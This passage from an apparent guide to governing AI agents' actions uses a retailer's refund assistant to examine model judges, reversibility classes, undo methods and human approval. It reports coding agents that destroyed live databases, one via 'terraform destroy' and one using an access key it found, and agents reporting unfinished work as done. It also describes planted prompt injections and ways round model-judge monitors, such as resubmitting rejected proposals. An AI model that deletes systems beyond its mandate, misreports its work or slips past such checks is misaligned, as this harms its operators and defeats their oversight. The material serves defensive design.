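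These rates may be out of date. Auto-review used GPT-5.4 at the time, and OpenAI announced in its release notes (2026) that this model would leave Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT. In July, Trajectory Labs found that 5.83 per cent of its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03 per cent in full-access mode. Full-access mode also removes the sandbox, so the difference can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Anthropic, a competitor, paid for the test and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

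### Google's semantic governance policies

Google sells a language model judge for business agents in general. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reported in November 2026 that it was in preview, an early release for customers to try. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* traces the judge to a research design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai.

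An administrator writes rules in plain English, up to 5,000 characters each, for a whole agent or for one tool. The judge checks each proposed tool call against those rules and against the user's request, and the call must pass both checks. If it fails either, the engine replaces the model's whole response with a denial message and logs the judge's reasons.

In Google's example, a finance agent may send quarterly results only to company addresses before the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a document contains a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts, the judge also denies the deletion, because the user never asked for it.

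The second check is weak for refunds, because a customer who asks for $400 in goodwill did ask for it, so the retailer would have to rely on its own rules. The judge's inputs are the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so Google tells customers to put facts such as the earnings date into the instructions. A fixed date is easy to include, but a customer's refund history changes, so the gateway would have to supply it separately.

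In Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the engine is connected to traffic between the agent and its model. It does not evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so the agent must receive each response whole. Because the engine sits between the agent and the model, it would not catch a script that calls the payment system without consulting the model. The sample configuration is fail-closed, meaning that it blocks traffic when the check cannot run.

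The same page gives a sample rule that requires UPS for shipments within the United States and DHL for shipments within the European Union. A policy engine could enforce this rule with two comparisons and would always give the same verdict for the same shipment. In Help Net Security's report, Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warns that the judge's verdicts may vary, and recommends a dry run before enforcement, with the judge recording verdicts but not blocking anything.

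### Rules first, then the judge

If the gateway can decide from recorded values, written rules are enough and no model judge is needed. For example, once the evidence for the $1,800 lost-parcel refund is complete, rules can test every condition. A rule check also takes a fraction of a second, while the median approval in Caper took 3.2 seconds.

Relying on a model judge alone makes sense only when nobody can list the acceptable actions in advance and something else limits the damage. Coding comes closest to meeting these conditions, but Anthropic and OpenAI still combine the judge with fixed controls. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules before the judge, and OpenAI advises customers to get the sandbox's limits right before teaching the judge to approve routine requests.

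Goodwill refunds need both written rules and a model judge. The gateway should check the written prohibitions first, because this takes little compute and the judge must not be able to overrule them. For example, if the retailer caps goodwill at $100 per order and one refund per customer every six months, the judge cannot approve a $400 refund, however persuasive the complaint.

Rules that let an action skip the judge need more care. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 51 of the 115 misses came from one such rule, which treated file edits as harmless. The retailer should let a refund skip the judge only if the rules have checked everything that makes it acceptable. A rule that checks only whether the reason is goodwill and the amount is below $100 is not enough.

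The judge then reviews what remains. It gets the written policy, the records the gateway has fetched and the customer's complaint, marked as a claim, but not the assistant's argument for the refund. If the judge approves, the payment goes ahead within the cap. If it objects, the gateway can send the refund to a person, because customers with a fair claim shouldn't be refused because a model misread their case. If the judge times out, the gateway holds the refund.

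The assistant must not be able to resubmit a rejected proposal until the judge approves it. If a judge missed 17 per cent of bad proposals and each verdict were independent, a bad proposal submitted three times would have a 43 per cent chance of being approved at least once (1 − 0.83³). Real verdicts on one case are probably not independent, so the true figure is likely to be lower, but rewording a proposal still gives the assistant another chance. The gateway should link repeated proposals, as it does when evidence is missing, and send any second goodwill proposal for the same order directly to a person.

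For the late birthday present, the gateway first confirms that the proposed $60 refund is below the cap and that the customer has had no goodwill refund in six months. The judge receives the carrier's record of a three-day delay, the $75 price and a complaint that mentions the missed birthday. It might conclude that the retailer let the customer down but that $60 is too much for a three-day delay on a $75 present. The gateway would then hold the payment, and a member of staff could approve it or propose a smaller refund.

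## Deciding whether an action can be undone, and preparing to undo it

Written rules and model judges both let some wrong actions through, and the damage then depends partly on whether anyone can reverse the action. If the assistant overwrites an internal note on an order, a member of staff can restore the old one, but nobody can make a customer forget another customer's address after the assistant has emailed it to them. A gateway set up in advance with this information can let the assistant edit notes freely and apply stricter checks to the email.

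### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into five classes by what recovery would take. The third column below applies the classes to the retailer.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up an order | Run it |
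| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Editing an internal note after saving the old text | Run it, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Booking a courier that the retailer can cancel for $10 | Ask first, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the order system | Ask every time |
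| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never run it without a person's authorisation |

Restoration returns the exact earlier state, while compensation uses a further action to reach an acceptable substitute. Cancelling the courier is compensation, because the $10 is gone.

An action counts as restorable only if it meets three conditions. A version history or a copy made beforehand must contain the full earlier state. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. If the assistant mistakenly cuts the price of a $900 sofa to $90, it can restore the old price from the log, but this doesn't undo purchases customers have already made at $90.

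The same tool can belong to different classes depending on its arguments, so the classifier starts from the tool's broadest effect and lowers the class only when a rule covers that specific form of call. It treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. Rules that lower a class need care because a database query that begins with SELECT, for example, looks like a read but may call a function that changes data.

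The published software is simpler than the suggested treatments. By default, it asks for approval of R2 to R4 actions and makes no decision about R0 and R1 actions, so the organisation's existing permissions still apply to them.

### Severity and permission are separate questions

The retailer can't judge whether an action can be undone from the assistant's permission to take it or from its severity, which is how much harm a mistake would do. A $5 refund to the wrong customer may be impossible to get back, but the loss is small. Switching off the online checkout for an hour on the busiest day of the year could cost far more, even though one command switches it on again. The assistant might have permission to do both.

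The gateway therefore has to consider all three. Waghmare and Sufi don't intend their classes to replace spending limits or authorisation, and they note that even a compensable action can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it. The retailer could reasonably let the assistant pay small irreversible refunds without approval but require approval to switch off the checkout. That departs from the suggested treatments, which are based only on reversibility.

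### Labels for 536 tools

Of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 333 "no effect", 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. These figures count tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

MCP already lets a server attach hints to its tools, such as whether a tool is read-only, is destructive, or deals with the outside world. The researchers translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with their own labels. The two differed for 118 tools, or 24.5 per cent, with the hints giving a stricter class for 85 and a laxer one for 33. Judged by the labels, a gateway relying on the hints would have skipped a required approval for 20 tools and requested an unnecessary one for 41.

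Part of the disagreement comes from the translation, which never produces "compensable", so all 13 comparable tools with that label had to differ. The labels are also drafts that the researchers wrote with AI help, so the disagreements don't show that the hints are wrong. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed, but no independent person rated any of them. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were laxer.

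The "restorable" label was the least stable. Sufi reviewed all 31 tools with that label and kept it for one. This matters because restorable tools are the only class an agent may use to change something without asking. The retailer could use the registry as a list of questions about its own tools, but it shouldn't let an action run based on a label it hasn't tested.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

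The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and counted the points where different policies would have paused for approval. The recordings came from two benchmarks and a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these runs, 949 contained planted malicious instructions, and the attack succeeded in 47. The researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47.

| Policy | Attack actions held for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
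|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every action that writes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web pages treated as harmless reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard applies the reversibility classes. Once an agent has read any data, the guard also treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such an action, because the address the agent requests can contain stolen information.

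That rule accounts for all 11 extra attacks, as the last row shows. The result therefore supports tracking where data goes more than it supports the five classes. The graph rules in FORGE also track where data goes.

All 11 extra attacks came from tests in which the agent used the chat service Slack. In the 21 ordinary Slack runs, approval requests rose by 13, from 34 to 47. Requests fell by four in office tasks, so the overall increase of nine understates the added burden in Slack. Every policy except the first produced about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, a workload discussed in the section on human approval. A replay can't show whether a person would have refused the attacks, or what the agent would have done next.

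### When undoing an action destroys later work

An agent's mistake often goes unnoticed for a while, and other people keep working in the meantime. To test what an undo does to their work, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, sometimes added a colleague's later edit, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's change:

| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
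|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier text restored | Earlier text restored | Earlier text restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing changed, edit kept | Agent's change removed, edit kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | Nothing changed, edit kept | Nothing changed, edit kept |

Restoring the whole file to its saved original erased the edit a colleague had made after the agent's change. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, so it can remove the agent's change and keep the rest. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve. Each result held in all four files tested, but the files differed only in their characters and line endings, so they amount to one case repeated four times.

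Undo commands also failed in less obvious ways. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, saves work in units called commits, and a "soft reset" removes the latest commit while keeping the files. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the agent had committed while merging two branches, the reset restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The next commit would then look like ordinary work, with no link to the second branch. When a colleague had committed after the agent, the reset removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place.

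In a database test, an agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action deleted both. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared only the start and end states would have reported success. Recovery software has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

A safer undo changes a value only if it is still the one the agent wrote. If the assistant wrongly marks an order as cancelled, for example, the retailer could reverse it with:

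```
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'shipped'
WHERE id = 'A-20417'
  AND status = 'cancelled';
```

If a staff member has since changed the status to "returned", the command matches no rows and leaves that change alone. This method worked as intended when Waghmare and Sufi tested it. However, they made all the later edits one at a time, so they did not test what happens when somebody edits a record during the undo.

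Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three. A name such as "close tab" or "undo" therefore isn't enough to show whether an action can be undone, and the retailer has to test the recovery with its own software.

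### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data-engineering courses. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the system, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. He had put the website in the same set-up as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had recommended keeping them apart. Terraform relies on a state file that lists everything it manages, and he had left that file on his old computer. With no record of the existing systems, Terraform began to create duplicates.

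Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what it had created. Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop the agent. The command deleted the network, the servers and a database holding two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared with the database.

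Grigorev paid for a higher level of support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the system, adding about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. He had not known that AWS would still have a copy, and he doesn't explain why it did.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. But the mistake could destroy the platform only because the agent had permission to delete live systems and the backups depended on the database they were meant to protect.

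Before the incident, Grigorev might well have classed the deletion as restorable, since AWS made a backup every night. The surviving backup contained the earlier state, but he couldn't restore it without AWS staff, so the deletion failed the second condition and was hard to recover. He has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, switched on deletion protection and stopped agents from running his Terraform commands. Every night, software now restores the latest backup into a new database and runs a query to check that it works.

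### Previewing a change and making it in stages

A dry run shows what an action would change without making the change. In Grigorev's case, the list of planned deletions would have included the live database. A gateway could require such a list as evidence and refuse any deletion that includes a system marked as live.

As with any approved request, the enforcement point should refuse the command if it would now delete something that the preview didn't list. A preview can miss indirect effects, such as an email that another program sends when an order's status changes. Some tools can't preview a change. A database can apply an update provisionally, count the affected rows and cancel it, but the tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made each update permanent before it returned. A preview adds at least one call and some delay to each action, and developers may have to build it first.

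Where a preview isn't enough, a staged rollout limits how much a mistake can affect. If the assistant proposes new stock levels for 40,000 products, the gateway could release 200, wait an hour while software watches for cancelled orders, and then release the rest. A mistake that shows up within the hour would affect only those 200 products. However, the change takes longer, and old and new figures exist side by side until it is complete. The method works for batches but not for a single refund, because paying even part of a wrong refund is a mistake.

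### Saving the earlier state

Prior-state capture means saving whatever an action will change and confirming that the copy exists before the action runs. This can make an otherwise irreversible action restorable. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, an organisation that relies on prior-state capture has to declare what it saves, how it would restore it and how long it keeps the copy. If the software can't confirm that the copy exists, the action goes back to its stricter class. When this happened in the file tests, the software classed the agent's edit as irreversible and withheld it.

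The copy can restore only what it contains, so saving a file before an edit can't justify letting the agent make a payment, change someone's access, or send the file to an outsider. The classifier checks only that somebody has confirmed that a copy exists. It doesn't make or test the copy, so Grigorev's nightly restore is worth imitating.

Copies take up storage, slow each action down, and may contain personal data that the retailer must protect and eventually delete. The benefit can be small. In the replay, the agents added text to files 59 times, and only 15 of those actions met the conditions for capture. Fourteen of the 15 were in runs with planted instructions, so capture would have avoided one approval request across 1,209 ordinary runs. A company whose agents mostly edit private files would probably benefit more.

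### Holding an action before it takes effect

A gateway can also accept an action but delay it, to leave time to notice a mistake. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its website, but it carried out deletions requested through an old part of its programming interface at once. It extended the delay to that part after another coding agent used it to delete a customer's live database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that the agent had found an access key on the user's computer that gave it full permissions on the account.

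Railway recovered the data. It keeps emergency backups at a separate site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) quotes the customer's founder as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the chief executive knew. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the interface would also wait 48 hours.

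The incident shows that a hold has to cover every route, including old ones that nobody remembers, as well as the backups. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's account, and Railway now delays their deletion too. The agent must not be able to end the hold early. The hold also has to last long enough for somebody to notice the deletion, and 48 hours may not be enough if it happens on a Friday evening.

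Delaying a deletion uses storage, and it can do harm when speed matters. If the retailer has published a customer's address by mistake, it should take the page down at once, although the gateway could keep a private copy for 48 hours.

### Undoing several steps

A task often involves several systems that can't all be rolled back together. Database researchers have had a method for this since 1987, called a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs those actions in reverse order. Before paying a refund, for example, the assistant might reserve the money from the daily limit, open a claim with the carrier, and upload the customer's complaint to that claim. If the payment then fails, the software withdraws the complaint, closes the claim and releases the money. If it closed the claim first, it might no longer be able to withdraw the complaint.

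The carrier may already have read the complaint, so this compensates for the action but does not restore the earlier state. Compensating actions can also fail, so the software has to store which ones remain and be able to repeat each safely. Designers can avoid some of this work by putting the step that is hardest to undo as late as possible.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their algorithm finds the earliest action with lasting effects that conflicts with the new request, keeps everything before it, and undoes what came after. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, it did about as well as starting over while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. The printed algorithm needs correcting before anyone copies it, because it undoes actions from the earliest to the latest, which would close the carrier's claim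 before withdrawing the complaint.

They also propose a measure of how easily an agent can change course, the reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = tools whose effects are absent or exactly reversible / all tools available for task T

If the retailer's assistant has eight tools, and three of them send emails, issue gift cards and pay refunds, the ratio ρ is 5/8, or 0.625. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ) × n that are costly or impossible to undo, which would be at least 15 of 40 actions for this assistant. The ratio is easy to calculate before a task starts, but it is based on the number of tools, not how often each is used. The estimate therefore holds only if the assistant uses its tools about equally often; an assistant that looks up 39 orders and pays one refund takes only one action that is costly or impossible to undo.

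They argue, more usefully, that a better model can't lower the cost of undoing an action that has already happened. This follows from how they define the classes, so it needs no experiment. To lower the cost, the retailer has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel or by delaying the step that can't be undone.

### Checking that the change took effect

An agent may report that it has finished an action or an undo when nothing has changed, or when it has also changed something else. Software therefore has to check the system's state afterwards, without relying on the agent's report.

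*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, which does this for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same, and a separate model checks both against fresh screenshots. Before a rollback, TaskVM lists the steps it would undo and marks any it can't reverse.

The agent with an undo function met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for a simpler agent using the same model, but took 2.2 times as long as the simpler agent. It succeeded in four of the six trials that tested restoration. The two comparison agents had no undo function and restored nothing, so this result shows only that adding one helps. The checker uses the same model as the agent, so the two may misread a screen in the same way. Where a system has records that software can query, querying them should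 be faster and more reliable than reading screenshots.

Researchers have studied recovery less than other parts of agent design. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it. The survey calls rollback "the rarest capability" in one of its headings.

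Checking once may not be enough to confirm that a payment has been refunded. Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* describes refunds for which the customer first has to supply bank details. Stripe marks such a refund as "succeeded" when it expects the money to arrive. If the customer's bank sends the money back, the status returns to "requires_action", and a refund left in that state fails 45 days after its creation. The retailer has to keep checking after the first "succeeded", or the customer may never receive the money.

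### Which class a refund belongs to

Once the assistant has refunded the $1,800, the retailer has few ways to get it back. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* says staff have "a very short window" to cancel a card refund by hand, if they can cancel it at all. Under Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, software can cancel only refunds that are still waiting for the customer to act. If the refund can't be canceled, the retailer has to ask the customer to pay again. Checkout.com's *Can a refund be canceled or voided?* says that payment company may be able to reverse a refund, and that otherwise the retailer can charge the same card again after telling the customer.

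Undoing a bank transfer depends even more on the customer who received the money. For transfers in euros, the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) lets the sender request a recall up to 13 months later. The recipient's bank passes on the request, and the recipient decides whether to return the money. If the recipient hasn't answered within 15 banking days, their bank must reply that the money won't be returned. The sender's bank must warn the sender at the outset that a recall doesn't guarantee getting the money back.

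"Hard to recover" therefore fits a paid refund best. The refund isn't restorable, because someone outside the retailer has received the money. It isn't safely compensable either, because a customer can refuse to pay or dispute a new charge, and the retailer can't know the cost in advance. If a fraudster has emptied the account and disappeared, the loss may be irreversible.

A short hold inside the retailer's own systems changes this:

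| Stage | Who can stop or reverse it | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in the retailer's queue | The gateway or the retailer's staff | Restorable |
| Just sent to the payment company | Staff, if the company still allows it | Hard to recover |
| Paid | Usually the customer has to agree | Hard to recover |

While the refund waits, the gateway can undo it completely by deleting it from the queue and releasing the reserved money. The hold has to be in the retailer's systems because the payment company's own window is too short and uncertain to rely on. The assistant also has to tell the customer that the retailer is reviewing the refund, not that the money is on its way. A customer who has heard that $1,800 is coming may spend it, and cancelling would then break a promise. For the same reason, the retailer should delay any automatic refund email, such as the one Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*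 describes, which goes out if the retailer has switched it on.

A refund can be cancelled while it is on hold but is hard to recover once paid. If nobody checks anything during the hold, it only makes the customer wait. With a four-hour hold on the $1,800 refund, the gateway could fetch the carrier's record again just before payment and cancel the refund if the parcel has arrived. The $180 refund is just as hard to recover, but the retailer might decide to pay it at once and risk a loss of that size rather than make every such customer wait.

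## Sending a proposal to a human approver

The four-hour hold on the $1,800 refund gives someone at the retailer time to stop a mistake. Whether they do depends largely on what the gateway shows them and how many other proposals they have approved that day.

### Which proposals need a person, and which person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage escalation rule. Deny rules run first, then rules that approve low-risk actions automatically, and a person decides whatever is left. The sorting depends on whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Every unclassified action therefore goes to a person, which can create a lot of work. The retailer's gateway denies actions that no rule covers, so staff see a proposal only when a written rule sends it to them.

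*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. For the retailer, that might mean escalating:

- refunds above $1,000, because they are hard to recover once paid
- refunds whose records conflict, such as a signed delivery and a complaint that nothing arrived
- goodwill refunds that the model judge objected to

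The gateway can still deny the $6,200 refund and return incomplete proposals without involving a human. When it requests approval, it has to do so before the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls an agent's request for approval after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

The approver should be someone who could authorise the payment themselves and who knows the work well enough to judge it. For the $1,800 refund, this might be the customer service manager on duty. It shouldn't be the support worker who asked the assistant for the refund, because they would be checking their own request. A developer who maintains the gateway is also a poor choice, since they may not know which carrier's scans are unreliable. Whoever it is should approve through a separate login that the assistant can't use. (A manager who approves without really checking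 may still get the blame, which the section on responsibility covers.)

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

People asked to approve an agent's actions can easily miss a dangerous one. Anthropic reported an experiment on this in August 2026, when it made auto mode, the model judge in Claude Code, the default on several plans. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

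Anthropic gives the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six, raising the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

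Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result supports a change it was making to the product. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. On the other hand, knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways, for example by clicking faster.

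The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands each side would have blocked. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easy for a model to recognise. In the test by Ji and colleagues, where permitted and forbidden targets looked alike, the same product missed most unsafe actions.

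Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss. The study is good evidence that a long series of mostly harmless prompts is a weak safeguard, but much weaker evidence about approval by a manager who sees 20 refunds a day with the records attached.

### What the usage data add

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Anthropic suggests that many users approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, but neither figure shows it. If 97 per cent of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent. Plans give users more to disagree with, and a user may reject one because they prefer a different design.

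About 48 per cent of active command-line users have created a rule that lets the agent run practically any code without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and 80 involved people who had turned on automatic approval. They accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. A gateway that prompts users too often may therefore end up with no human check if they can switch the prompts off.

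Anthropic's last comparison measured real harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of these sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

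Those sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Developers may keep manual approval for live systems, where mistakes do more damage, and use auto mode for routine work. That alone could produce the gap. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions under auto mode, auto mode's percentage would fall without any difference in safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

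### What independent experiments found

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment run without company backing. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

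| | Person approves every action | Model decides what to ask about | Person sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved, of those shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked, of all seven | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. In the second group, seven of the ten prompts concerned unrequested actions, and participants still approved nearly half of those actions. People in the third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

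The results in the third column are less certain than the others because Yan recruited some of its participants later, without random assignment, and each person saw only the actions their own rules escalated. Unrequested actions also aren't always harmful, and nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the study couldn't measure fatigue that builds up over weeks.

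*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the share they approved rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the share where they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because there are so many. But later reviews took longer, possibly because the reviewers had a backlog. Approval rates also can't show whether the reviewers missed more mistakes or the code had improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

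Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it, can affect even an approver's first decision of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

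People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found in an experiment that members of the US public and cadets at the US Military Academy both rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9 per cent. The retailer's managers may therefore refuse refunds that customers are owed, as well as approve refunds that they aren't owed.

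### What the approver should see

A prompt may give the approver too little information to judge the proposal. Of the 290 user reports about agents and files, 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script it starts could do almost anything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of what to show an approver. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approver who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

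The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Parameters, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
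| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last screen contained only information from the log, but it stated the combined effect in one place and linked it to the steps that caused it. After adjustment, arranging the information this way cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points more, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so it may have made no difference. It didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where the last two screens each led to seven wrong approvals out of 30.

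The volunteers with the shortest description still stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study. They had more reason to be suspicious, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. A manager who sees one bad refund among several hundred good ones will probably do worse than these volunteers, even with the best screen.

For the $1,800 refund, the retailer's screen might look like this:

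```
REFUND $1,800 to the card that paid for order A-20417

Why you are asked   Refunds above $1,000 need a manager
Policy              Refund if the parcel never arrived
Customer            Says nothing has arrived        [open message]
Carrier             Last scan at depot, 6 October   [open record]
Already refunded    $0                              [open history]
Not known           Where the parcel is now
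If this is wrong    Customer must agree to repay

[Approve]    [Reject]    [Propose another amount]
```

The gateway fills in every line from the records it fetched, and the policy line should quote the retailer's own wording. The "Not known" line is there because Hossain and colleagues want gaps in the evidence shown as gaps. The repayment line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Rejecting takes one click, the same as approving, because people correct fewer mistakes when correcting them takes more effort.

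The screen doesn't show the assistant's explanation or confidence. The manager can open the explanation after reading the records, when it is less likely to influence how they interpret them.

The third button lets the manager correct a refund without rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can either confirm an action or take back control and change its parameters. The retailer's gateway treats a changed amount as a new proposal and checks it against the rules again.

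A well-organised screen can also mislead. In a separate test, the software that Hossain and colleagues built to detect forbidden consequences flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as undecided. When the software misses a violation, the screen may falsely reassure the approver. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary.

### Citigroup's mistaken trade

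Banks have used screens like this for years, and one trade in May 2022 shows what can go wrong even without AI. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each published an account of it in a *Final Notice* (2024).

A trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value. This created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked one field showing the order's value. Because a price feed was down, the software had used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected.

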